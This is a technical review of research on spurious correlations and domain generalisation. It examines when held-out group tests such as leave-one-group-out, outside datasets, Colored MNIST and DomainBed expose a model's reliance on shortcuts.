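Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, ask when a difference between training and test data can reliably show whether a model relies on spurious correlations. The answer depends on comparing two models: one that uses everything that predicts the label in the training data, and one that uses only the core features. The test data can reveal the cost of a shortcut if

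accuracy of the core-only model on the new data > accuracy of the all-features model on the new data.

A benchmark that meets these conditions is well-specified. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) calls a benchmark misspecified when models that use all the correlations in the training data still do well on the new data. The comparison assumes that the core features relate to the label in the same way in both datasets. If the medical sign also became less reliable at the new hospital, a drop in performance could no longer be attributed to the shortcut.

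An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that the non-causal correlations in the data must either reverse outside the training distribution or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there.

How much lower can be calculated in a simple model, a version with one core feature and one shortcut of the model that Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) use in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Each feature is now a number, normally distributed around one mean for sick patients and around the opposite mean for healthy ones. The two classes are equally common, and the features are independent of each other within each class. Let a be the mean of the core feature for sick patients divided by its standard deviation, and let b and b′ be the same ratio for the shortcut in the training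 data and in the new data. The spread of each feature stays the same. The linear classifier that is best on the training data then has an accuracy of

- Φ(√(a² + b²)) on the training distribution,
- Φ((a² + bb′)/√(a² + b²)) on the new data,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that uses only the core feature has accuracy Φ(a) on both. It wins on the new data if

b′ < a(√(a² + b²) − a)/b.

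The right-hand side is positive, so the core-only classifier can do better on the new data even if the shortcut does not reverse. Suppose the core feature alone gives 75% accuracy in training, the shortcut alone gives 85%, and the two together give 89%. The core-only classifier then does better if the shortcut's accuracy on the new data is below about 64%. The combined classifier scores 64% if the shortcut becomes useless and 24% if the shortcut is right for only 10% of patients.

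Between 64% and 85%, the combined classifier does worse on the new data than in training because the shortcut has weakened, but it would do even worse without the shortcut. A drop in this range shows that the model uses an unstable feature, but not that removing the feature would help.

### Why this conflicts with accuracy on the line

On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on data from their training sources also have higher accuracy on data from new ones. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, take the formal definition of this accuracy on the line from Miller and colleagues (2021). For every model f,

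|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy of f) − m · Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy of f)| ≤ ε.

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, m is the slope, and ε is the allowed distance from the line. If m is positive, the two accuracies rise together. Many researchers have read this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

The hospital example shows why it may mean something else. Suppose several models train on A and B, and each follows the mark for a different proportion q of patients, chosen at random, and the medical sign for the rest. Their in-distribution accuracy is 75 + 10q percent. If the mark reverses at C, their accuracy there is 75 − 65q percent, so a model loses 6.5 points at C for every point it gains at A and B. If C has the same practice as the others and the mark is right for 85% of its patients, accuracy at C is also 75 + 10q percent. The models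 then lie exactly on a rising line, even though the best of them relies entirely on the mark.

In their 2025 benchmark paper, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude that data that can test for shortcuts should not show a strong positive correlation, and they criticise most leading benchmarks for showing one. This argument holds only if the models differ in how much they use the shortcut. Suppose that all the models follow the mark for half of the patients and differ only in how well they read the medical sign. Reading the sign better then raises both accuracies by the same amount, so the line rises even if the mark reverses at C and every model loses 37.5 points there. The pattern therefore depends partly on which models researchers train. Teney and colleagues found other patterns in some real datasets when they used a more diverse set of models.

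A negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not prove that a model uses a shortcut either. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to produce one.

### Failures hidden inside a group

A shortcut can also fail for some patients in a left-out hospital without lowering the hospital's score. Suppose the mark is right for 85% of C's patients overall, but for only 10% of those in one ward, who make up a tenth of the total. It is then right for about 93% of the others. The held-out score is still 85% and the gap is zero, even though the model is wrong about 90% of the patients in that ward.

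Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such subsets in chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 models on four collections to distinguish images with any abnormal finding from images with none, and tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across models, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. They then used an optimisation method to select test images that made this correlation as low as possible. The correlation was −0.60 on a selection of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the collection.

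A search for negative correlations might find some by chance, so the researchers used one set of models to select the images and another to measure the correlation. The correlation was still negative, and it stayed negative, though weaker, when the two sets had different network architectures. Randomly selected images still showed the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The result shows that whatever raises accuracy on the four training collections tends to lower it on these images. It does not identify the feature responsible, and features that people cannot see or describe may be among the causes.

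### Relations that stay the same

Another approach, from work on causation, is to look for relations that stay the same across groups rather than for a drop in the score. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the observation that a causal model generally predicts as well after someone intervenes on its inputs as before, while a model built on other correlations may predict very badly. The method collects all the models whose predictive accuracy is the same across settings. With high probability, the causal model is among them, provided that the settings differ in other respects but share the same mechanism for producing the outcome.

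Comparing a feature's accuracy across hospitals can catch a shortcut that leave-one-group-out cross-validation misses. If the mark is right for 90%, 80% and 85% of patients at three hospitals, and the medical sign is right for 75% at each, no held-out gap appears. The mark's accuracy still varies between hospitals, however. With 1,000 patients per hospital, the difference between 90% and 80% is more than six standard errors. With 50 per hospital, it is 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. This method would select the medical sign, although the mark is more accurate at all three hospitals.

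However, the researcher must have the features as separate variables, and an X-ray is only a grid of pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposes a way around this, which is to train a network to represent the input so that the same classifier, applied to that representation, is the best possible in every group. A representation of the mark would fail because a marked patient has a 90% chance of being sick at A and an 80% chance at B. A representation of the medical sign would pass because a patient with the sign has a 75% chance of being sick at each.

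This requirement is hard to impose exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the training objective. The penalty is large when a small change to the classifier would improve it in one group. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies groups with two binary features, much like the hospitals here, and shows that a practical version can fail even when the training groups are representative, because a classifier can have a small penalty without being invariant in the intended sense.

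If the mark matched the label for exactly 85% of patients at every hospital, comparing hospitals could not show that it was a shortcut. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) state the corresponding requirement, which they call falsity exposure, in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* Any function of the spurious features that has the same relation to the label in every group must carry no information about the label. They prove that if a function violates this requirement, the best predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint will use it and will fail when the function's relation to the label changes. In their setting, an algorithm forms the groups from knowledge of a suspected shortcut. With two shortcuts of different strength, the usual split into majority and minority examples exposes only the stronger one, so the model still uses the weaker one.

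They also require each label to be equally common in all groups. Suppose the medical sign is present in 75% of sick patients and 25% of healthy ones at every hospital. At a hospital where half of the patients are sick, a patient with the sign has a 75% chance of being sick. At one where a tenth are sick, the chance is 25%. If we compared these probabilities, we would reject a valid medical sign because the hospitals have different proportions of sick patients.

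### How many groups are needed

A model can combine several shortcuts so that their changes cancel out. Suppose two marks are each measured as a number with a standard deviation of 1. At hospital A, the mean for sick patients is 2 for the first mark and 1 for the second, and at hospital B it is 1 and 2. (Healthy patients have the opposite means.) Each mark's mean changes between the hospitals, but their sum has a mean of 3 at both. A classifier based on this sum is 98% accurate at A and at B, so its relation to the label looks stable. At a third hospital with means of 1 and −2, the sum has a mean of −1 and the accuracy is 24%.

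Adding the third hospital to the training data solves the problem. A combination has the same mean at A and B only if it gives the two marks equal weight, t. Its mean is then 3t at A and B but −t at the third hospital, and these are equal only if t is zero. In general, each hospital adds one equation that a deceptive combination must satisfy, and each independent shortcut adds one weight that can be adjusted to satisfy these equations.

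Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the corresponding result for invariant risk minimisation. Let E be the number of training groups and d the number of dimensions of the features whose relation to the label varies between groups. If the observed data are a linear function of the underlying features and the method learns a linear representation, then

- with E > d, the best solution uses only the invariant features;
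- with E ≤ d, it relies on features that vary between groups.

In the second case, some predictor even uses none of the invariant features and still has a lower training error than the best predictor that uses only those features. The proof assumes unlimited examples from every group, so collecting data from more patients at the same hospitals would not help. For complex data, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect d to be much larger than E. A model that could pick up 100 independent peculiarities of hospitals would need training data from 101 hospitals.

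When the data are a non-linear function of the features, as with images, the guarantee is even weaker. A predictor can be almost optimal by the method's objective and almost identical to the ideal predictor on the training groups, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model on groups that differ enough from them. If the correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. Only training groups that roughly cover the range of possible groups prevent this.

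The guarantee in *Invariant Risk Minimization* also requires many groups, in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation, but two were often enough in the paper's experiments. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that in such problems only the causal representation has the same relation to the label in both groups. It is hard to know in advance whether that holds for a given set of hospitals.

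A researcher who knows some of the shortcuts can reduce d instead of finding more hospitals. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* shows that ordinary linear regression has high error on new domains when there are fewer training domains than dimensions of domain-dependent features. It proposes randomising the features known to be spurious, for instance by adding or removing marks at random, while leaving the useful ones unchanged. The remaining shortcuts may then be few enough for the available groups.

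Far fewer groups can also be enough if the aim is more modest. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) ask how many groups a learner must sample from the meta-distribution, the assumed population of groups, to keep its error below a threshold τ in nearly all of them. They assume that some available rule is reasonably good in every group. Their answer depends on the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of groups such that, however the set is divided in two, some available rule has an error clearly below τ on every group in one part and above τ on every group in the other.

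In the example of three hospitals with a single mark, if τ is 30%, the medical sign's error of 25% is below τ at every hospital, while the mark's error at C is 90%, above τ, if the mark reverses there. The set containing only C therefore has the property. No set of two hospitals has it, because two hospitals can be divided in four ways and there are only two rules, so the dimension is 1. For richer sets of rules, the dimension grows at most in proportion to their VC dimension (a standard measure of how many patterns a set of rules can fit) times a logarithmic factor.

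Dwork and colleagues analyse a learner that picks the rule with the lowest error on its worst training group. If the mark is right for 90%, 80% and 85% of patients at the three training hospitals, this learner will also pick the mark. That is acceptable under their assumptions, because a hospital where the mark fails must then be rare in the population. Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, want a model that works at any hospital, however unusual.

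Nagarajan and colleagues argue that assuming a meta-distribution is pointless with only three or four training groups, as in several common benchmarks, because so few groups can hardly represent one. The task is then as hard as doing well in the worst possible group.

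## Experiments in which the shortcut is known

When a model's score drops at a left-out hospital, researchers usually can't check whether a shortcut caused the drop. They can if they planted the shortcut themselves, or if existing data contains a known shortcut and they can measure how much the model relies on it. Most of the networks in these experiments are small by today's standards, so their exact scores matter less than which kinds of test data expose the known shortcut.

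### Colored MNIST

The best-known planted shortcut is the colour in Colored MNIST, a dataset based on MNIST's 70,000 handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the dataset along with invariant risk minimisation.

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25, so that a model that reads shapes perfectly is right for only 75% of images.
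3. Colour each image red or green according to its label after step 2, then swap the colour with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9, depending on the group.

The colour therefore indicates the right label for 90%, 80% and 10% of images in the three groups, the same percentages as for the mark that reverses at hospital C. Recent papers such as *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) still use the dataset. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) used several methods to train models on two groups at a time and tested them on the third, which is leave-one-group-out cross-validation. The table shows the accuracy on each left-out group.

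| Training method | Colour right for 90% | Colour right for 80% | Colour right for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 72.4% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| Adaptive risk minimisation | 81.9% | 74.5% | 10.2% |
| TCRI | 54.7% | 60.1% | 53.0% |

The hospital example gave 75%, 75% and 10%, so ordinary training behaves almost like a learner that uses only the better feature. We should expect this here, because with two yes-or-no features, the most accurate rule follows the more reliable feature whenever they disagree.

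The highest accuracy a model can reach from shapes alone is known, so even a high score can show that a model used the shortcut. Adaptive risk minimisation, which adjusts the model to unlabelled examples from each new group, scored 81.9% on one group. This is above the limit for shapes alone, so the model must have used colour. With real data, where this limit is unknown, a researcher would have taken the score for a success.

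TCRI, Salaudeen and Koyejo's method, is designed to keep only features whose relation to the label is stable. They take its similar scores across the groups as a sign that it does so. But random guessing also gives similar scores across the groups, at 50%, and TCRI scores only 3 to 10 points above that. Similar scores on all the left-out groups are weak evidence that a model uses core features unless the scores are also high.

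How researchers choose settings can change the result as much as the training method does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports scores of 50.0%, 50.1% and 10.0% for ordinary training on the same three groups, with settings chosen by an inner leave-one-group-out loop. The likely reason is that only two groups remain for the inner loop, which trains on one and tests on the other. If one of them has reversed colours, a model that learns the colour scores 10% or 20% in the inner test, while a model that learns nothing scores 50%, so its settings are chosen. Leaving out whole groups is normally the better way to choose settings for new groups, but it can fail badly with so few groups.

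### A second group with reversed colours

Salaudeen and Koyejo also added a fourth group. They chose the settings for these runs using data from the left-out group, which nobody could do for a truly new one. In the original design, models trained in the ordinary way scored 26.5% on the reversed group. The score fell to 16.3% when the added group was one in which the colour is right for 70% of images, and rose to 52.6% when it was instead one in which the colour is right for only 20%.

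When one reversed group is left out, the other now stays in the training data. Colour is then right for only 63% of the training images, less often than shape, so the best rule would use only shape and score 75%. The network scored 52.6%, which is what a model would get by following colour for about a third of the images and shape for the rest. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which minimises the error on the worst training group, improved more, from 26.0% with three groups to 71.4%.

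The smaller drop is a correct signal because colour predicts the right label for exactly half of the images in the four groups combined, so using it would do little to improve the accuracy of a model trained on all of them. The smaller drop also shows that the size of a drop depends on how much the left-out group differs from the others. If only one hospital has a reversed practice, leaving it out causes a large drop. If two do, leaving out one causes a smaller drop because the other is still in the training data.

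A newer version, the Rotated-Colored MNIST in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), makes drops in score harder to interpret because each group has its own rotation angle as well as its own colour rule. A low score on a left-out group could come from the reversed colours or from the unfamiliar angle. The same problem arises with a new hospital, which differs from the others in several ways at once.

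### Recombined and wholly new colours

Colored MNIST makes the shortcut stronger than the core feature by corrupting a quarter of the labels. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, objected that this forces a network to rely on colour, and built datasets with correct labels. In their coloured digits, 80% of the training images of each digit have the colour assigned to that digit, and the rest have colours not assigned to any digit. Two other datasets show objects such as boats, dogs and buses, cut out of photographs and pasted onto plain colours or scenes.

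The same network classified three kinds of test images: some with the usual colours or scenes, some with colours or scenes that never appeared in training, and some in which every object had the colour or scene of a different class. With nine classes, random guessing gives 11% accuracy.

| Dataset | Usual | Wholly new | Another class's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.6% | 53.3% | 38.7% |
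| Objects on colours | 90.6% | 26.8% | 1.1% |
| Objects on scenes | 81.1% | 45.3% | 29.2% |

The score of 1.1% is hard to explain without the shortcut. If the pictures were only hard to recognise, the network would be right about one time in nine. Instead it was almost always wrong, as it would be if it predicted the object that usually has that colour. The score of 26.8% on new colours is less informative. An unfamiliar colour isn't associated with any class, so the shortcut no longer helps, but the colour may also make the object harder to recognise.

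A further experiment separates these two effects. Ahmed and colleagues recoloured the 20% minority of the training digits with other digits' colours, which gave the network counterexamples to the colour rule. Its accuracy on recombined colours rose from 38.7% to 97.6%, about one point below the 98.7% it scored on the usual colours, so it had nearly stopped using the rule. On wholly new colours it scored only 85.1%. Most of this 14-point drop from the usual colours therefore comes from unfamiliar colours rather than from the planted shortcut. A researcher who tested only on new colours might have attributed the drop to the shortcut.

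Testing on new colours can also miss a difference between models. On the objects with plain backgrounds, two methods for reducing reliance on the shortcut scored 55.0% and 55.6% on new colours, but 27.4% and 51.6% on recombined colours. The first still relied on colour far more than the second.

A left-out group may recombine features seen in training or introduce new ones. For example, hospital C might use the same corner mark as A and B but put it on images of healthy patients, or it might have a scanner and labels that no other hospital uses. The second case is probably more common when the groups are institutions, and a drop in performance is more ambiguous in that case.

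### Dogs and backgrounds

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) tested recombined backgrounds in more realistic pictures. They used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of location, and discarded those in which a captioning program found no dog.

In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background. In the easiest case, bulldogs appear in deserts, dachshunds in jungles, labradors on dirt and corgis in snow. This holds for 97% of the pictures in one training group and 87% in the other, and the remaining pictures show all four breeds on beaches. The test pictures swap the backgrounds, so every bulldog is on dirt and every labrador is in a desert. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share two others, and the test pictures swap the two pairs of backgrounds.

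All the methods scored 98–99% on new pictures from the training distribution. On the swapped backgrounds, ordinary training of ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 71–77% in the three one-to-one tests and 53–84% in the three many-to-many tests. The errors suggest that the networks relied on the backgrounds. In the hardest one-to-one test, the most common mistake was to label dachshunds in snow as labradors, the breed that had appeared in snow during training. The scores were still far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the networks had also learned a good deal about the breeds. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly an ordinary classifier did, so the scores do not measure how much a typical background shortcut lowers accuracy.

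They did not leave out one training group at a time, but the design shows how a model that relied only on background would score. In the one-to-one version, such a model trained on the first group would score about 90% on the second. It would correctly label the 87% of pictures with the usual backgrounds and, by chance, a quarter of the beach pictures. In the other direction it would score about 98%. Both held-out gaps would be zero, yet the model would get every swapped picture wrong.

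Leave-one-group-out does worse on the easiest many-to-many version. In one training group, all the bulldogs are on dirt and all the dachshunds are in jungles, and in the other group the backgrounds are reversed. A background rule learned from one group fails completely on the other, so the test would signal a shortcut, but a model trained on both groups can't use that rule. That model can still learn that dirt or jungle means a bulldog or a dachshund. The test would miss this coarser rule because the rule holds in both groups, even though it fails when pairs of breeds swap backgrounds.

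### Planted shortcuts since 2025

Several recent experiments directly change the suspected feature in the test data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured patch in the corner of some of the dog pictures. As the share of dog pictures with a patch rose, accuracy fell both on ships with a patch and on dogs without one. This graded effect is good evidence that the network used the patch as a shortcut, because nothing else about the training pictures changed.

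Models do not always learn a planted shortcut. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers trained classifiers on recordings that paired each target sound with a particular background sound, such as birds with wind. On clean recordings, these classifiers recognised every target sound less often than classifiers trained on clean data did. The researchers then tested the same classifier with and without the background sound, and found evidence of a shortcut for four of the five pairs, but not for dogs with a clock. The classifiers trained on paired sounds therefore scored lower on dogs in clean recordings even though the researchers found no sign that they used the clock as a cue.

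The ideal test changes the input in a way that cannot change the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* applies such a test to models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values without changing their order doesn't affect the outcome. It does change many of the model's input features. Stretching reduced the model's R², the share of variation it explains, from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change had an R² of 0.45 both before and after.

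The restricted model looked much worse on the original problems but did better on the altered ones, which is the formal condition for a test that can reveal the harm from a shortcut. The argument works only because altering the problems leaves the correct answer unchanged. For algorithms that use the values themselves, stretching also changes which algorithm wins, so a drop in performance may mean only that the model failed to follow that change. Testing on a left-out hospital doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same either.

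### When outside datasets miss a known shortcut

In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) compared a reversed test set for melanoma with outside datasets, which researchers more often have. Photographs of skin lesions often contain artefacts such as rulers, ink marks and dark corners. The researchers split one collection so that most of these artefacts were linked to melanoma in opposite directions in the training and test sets. At the strongest setting, the correlation between dark corners and melanoma was 0.36 in the training set and −0.44 in the test set.

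An ordinary network scored an AUROC of 0.58 on the reversed test. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything around the lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion, the same network scored above 0.72 without retraining. It had evidently learned to use features of the lesion too, but the artefacts had outweighed them in its predictions.

They also tested the networks on four outside datasets. As they strengthened the artefact bias in the training data, scores on the reversed test fell steeply, while scores on the outside datasets changed much less. Part of this difference arose because the reversal in the test set became stronger along with the training bias. Still, a team with only the outside datasets would have seen little sign of a severe bias. Training that reduced reliance on the artefacts helped mainly on outside datasets that contained similar artefacts, and a left-out dataset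 without rulers cannot show whether a model relies on them.

Whether a shortcut appears can also depend on which dataset is left out. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a language model on each of two collections of Urdu news and tested it on the other, which is leave-one-dataset-out with two datasets. In the first collection, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In the second, both kinds average about 165. The model trained on the first collection labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles in the second as fake, as a rule that treats longer articles as fake would. The model trained on the second collection worked fairly well on the first, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.77.

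This is weaker evidence than an experiment with a planted shortcut would give, because the collections also differ in topic and Haroon did not shorten the articles in the second collection to see whether the predictions changed. The paper also reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for the failed direction, which cannot be right, since the counts imply about 0.34.

### Measuring reliance by splitting the test data

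If a program can compute the suspected shortcut, a researcher can measure a model's reliance on it without a second dataset. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) developed a four-step method for doing this in question answering, where a model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. One shortcut is to pick words close to where the question's words appear in the passage.

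1. For each test question, compute the feature, here the distance between the correct answer and the nearest question word.
2. Choose a threshold and split the questions into those where the shortcut works and those where it doesn't.
3. Score the model on many random samples from each part, which gives a range of scores for each.
4. Subtract the top of the lower range from the bottom of the higher one. If the ranges overlap, the measured reliance is zero.

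The result is a conservative lower bound, since another threshold might show a larger difference. It can also be misleading, because the questions on which the shortcut fails may be harder for other reasons. Mikula and colleagues therefore made the same comparison for the people who had annotated the questions, and found a considerable difference only for answer length. A model's measured reliance can also fall because the model gets worse on the easier questions, so the score on the harder ones has to be reported too.

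*UNMASK* (2026) uses a stricter split for text classifiers. It selects only examples that contain the suspected cue but don't have the label the cue suggests, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent. These examples are the natural counterpart of Ahmed and colleagues' recombined colours.

Mikula and colleagues found that outside scores can improve even when reliance on a shortcut increases. One training method meant to reduce reliance on word distance raised the average score on three outside datasets by 2.8 points, and the score on one of them by 7.5 points. But measured reliance on word distance also rose by 1.1 points, so judging the method by its outside scores alone would have made it look successful.

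### Do outside scores rank models by shortcut reliance?

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, turned this into a general comparison. They took ten question-answering models, five of them among the most downloaded and five that they trained themselves. All had learned from SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about text passages. The team ranked the models in two ways:

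- by accuracy on each of five outside datasets that earlier papers had used to test generalisation;
- by reliance on five documented shortcuts, measured on SQuAD's own validation questions with the splitting method, as the relative loss of accuracy where the shortcut fails.

The shortcuts were to assume that the answer is close to the question's words, shares words with the question, matches the question's rare keywords, has a typical length, or is the first-mentioned name or place of the right type. Kendall's τ measured how well two rankings of the models agreed. It is the number of pairs of models ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means that the models with the best scores are also the least reliant on shortcuts, and 0 means no relation.

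| Dataset | τ with average shortcut ranking | Average reliance of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Two of the five outside datasets thus predicted shortcut reliance much less well than the ordinary test on SQuAD. Choosing the best model on NaturalQuestions would have meant choosing T5-Large, whose average reliance is 4.7%, when another model had 3.6%. Averaging the outside scores gave a τ of 0.76, no better than AdversarialQA alone.

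The advantage of the other three datasets over SQuAD is less certain. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.70 amounts to two or three pairs. If the models are ordered by average measured reliance instead of average rank, TriviaQA and SQuAD each put five pairs in the wrong order, and NaturalQuestions puts 20. NaturalQuestions therefore clearly fails, but the data hardly show that TriviaQA is better than an in-distribution test.

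### Shortcuts that datasets share

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Štefánik and colleagues trained a separate RoBERTa-Large model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the shortcuts known from SQuAD. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy as the SQuAD model when the shortcuts failed. Even the AdversarialQA model relied significantly on three of the seven shortcuts examined, and the NewsQA model on four. Some of these losses may have another cause, since SQuAD's questions were new to every model except the one trained on them, and an unfamiliar style could hurt accuracy most on the harder questions. Still, the same shortcuts clearly work in several of the datasets, just as the mark works when all the hospitals put it on sick patients.

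Shared shortcuts do not explain which datasets make good tests, however. Models trained on TriviaQA rely heavily on the shortcuts, yet it gave the best ranking of the ten models. NaturalQuestions gave the worst, although models trained on it rely on the shortcuts much less. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of the passages is responsible. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions passages contain references within the text, so scores on these datasets may mostly reflect how well a model handles such features. A drop in score would then be caused by new content rather than by a shortcut.

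The study tests only ten models and five shortcuts. Nine of the models have an average reliance between 3.6% and 5.2%, so small measurement errors could change their ranking. None is a large general-purpose model like those now in wide use. The study includes only shortcuts that researchers have already documented and that most of the models use. All ten models had their largest measured reliance on answer length, but this was also the one feature for which people showed a similar difference, so some of that reliance may reflect ordinary difficulty. No dataset had a τ above 0.29 with answer length.

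### From outside datasets to left-out groups

Štefánik and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on others, without rotating the datasets' roles. In leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation, a model tested on NaturalQuestions would have trained on the other five datasets together. Its training data would have included several formats, and a shortcut that works in SQuAD but fails in NewsQA would have been less useful. The correlations could therefore be higher or lower than those in the table.

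The study also measured plain accuracy on the outside datasets rather than the held-out gap, but the gap for NaturalQuestions would also have included the accuracy lost to its unfamiliar format.

If answers tend to be close to the question's words in all six datasets, leaving out each dataset in turn will again fail to reveal that a model relies on this shortcut. Splitting each left-out dataset by the distance between the answer and the question's words would reveal it, because even a dataset in which the shortcut usually works contains some questions on which it fails.

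## What large benchmarks of held-out domains show

Machine-learning researchers have run leave-one-group-out tests on a much larger scale than a hospital team could, using thousands of networks and many training methods meant to avoid shortcuts. The early results looked reassuring because ordinary training did as well as the special methods, and networks that were more accurate on familiar groups were usually more accurate on left-out ones too. Later studies examined whether the left-out groups in these benchmarks could have exposed a shortcut.

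### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for learning from some groups to predict in others, but they had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Some did not explain how they chose the settings and may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced the DomainBed benchmark in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* to compare such methods under equal conditions. They compared eight of them with empirical risk minimisation, which is ordinary training that minimises average error and ignores groups. On each of seven image datasets, they left out each group in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

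The table gives the average accuracy on left-out groups when held-out images from the training groups decide the settings.

| Dataset | Groups | Ordinary training | Best of the eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 colour rules | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 rotation angles | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| PACS | 4 styles, from photos to sketches | 85.7% | 86.0% |
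| Office-Home | 4 styles | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife cameras | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| DomainNet | 6 styles | 41.2% | 41.8% |

The last column makes the special methods look better than they are, because it picks the best one for each dataset after the fact, and the best one differs between datasets. Averaged over all seven datasets, the best single method scored 67.2% and ordinary training 67.0%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was due to a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning. They added that some of the other methods might still outperform ordinary training if given the same improvements.

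Scores vary far more between left-out groups than between training methods. In VLCS, ordinary training scored 97.6% when the Caltech101 photographs were left out and 63.3% when the LabelMe photographs were. These are scores on left-out groups, not held-out gaps, so they do not show whether the LabelMe photographs are unfamiliar or just hard to classify.

### Three ways to choose a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method for new groups is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. They compared three ways of doing so:

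- **Training-group validation.** Hold back a fifth of the images in each training group and choose the setting with the best accuracy on them. Ordinary training then averaged 67.0% on the left-out groups.
- **Leave-one-group-out.** Run an inner loop that leaves out each training group in turn. The average was 63.8%.
- **Oracle.** Choose with images from the test group itself. The average was 68.9%. They did not consider this a valid test, since nobody has labelled data from a truly new group, and they allowed each method only 20 looks at those images.

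Leaving out groups did worst, which is surprising given the theoretical case for it. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, where the inner loop has only two groups and the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. On the other six datasets the averages were 69.5% and 68.7%, so the inner loop lowered accuracy by less than a point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned against concluding that training-group validation is the right choice in general.

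### What has held up

Ordinary training has continued to match the special methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes DomainBed, which by then covered 14 methods, as showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues observed in 2025 that ordinary training still often had the highest accuracy on popular benchmarks.

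WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets from practical problems such as cancer detection and satellite mapping, made the tests more realistic. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports that large performance drops remain on these datasets, even for methods that do well on artificial tasks.

The tie could mean that ordinary training avoids harmful shortcuts, or that the benchmarks contain few shortcuts that fail in the left-out group. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already noted that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the group changes how images relate to labels, which favours the second explanation. In the others, a new group mostly brings different-looking images, such as sketches instead of photographs, so removing shortcuts helps little. They also doubted that the tasks were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would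 collect and label some, and suggested using different hospitals or cities as the groups instead.

### Accuracy on the line

A second finding seemed to support the reassuring view. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many models on pairs of datasets and found that models with higher accuracy on one dataset had higher accuracy on the other, in a roughly linear relationship. This held across network architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training times.

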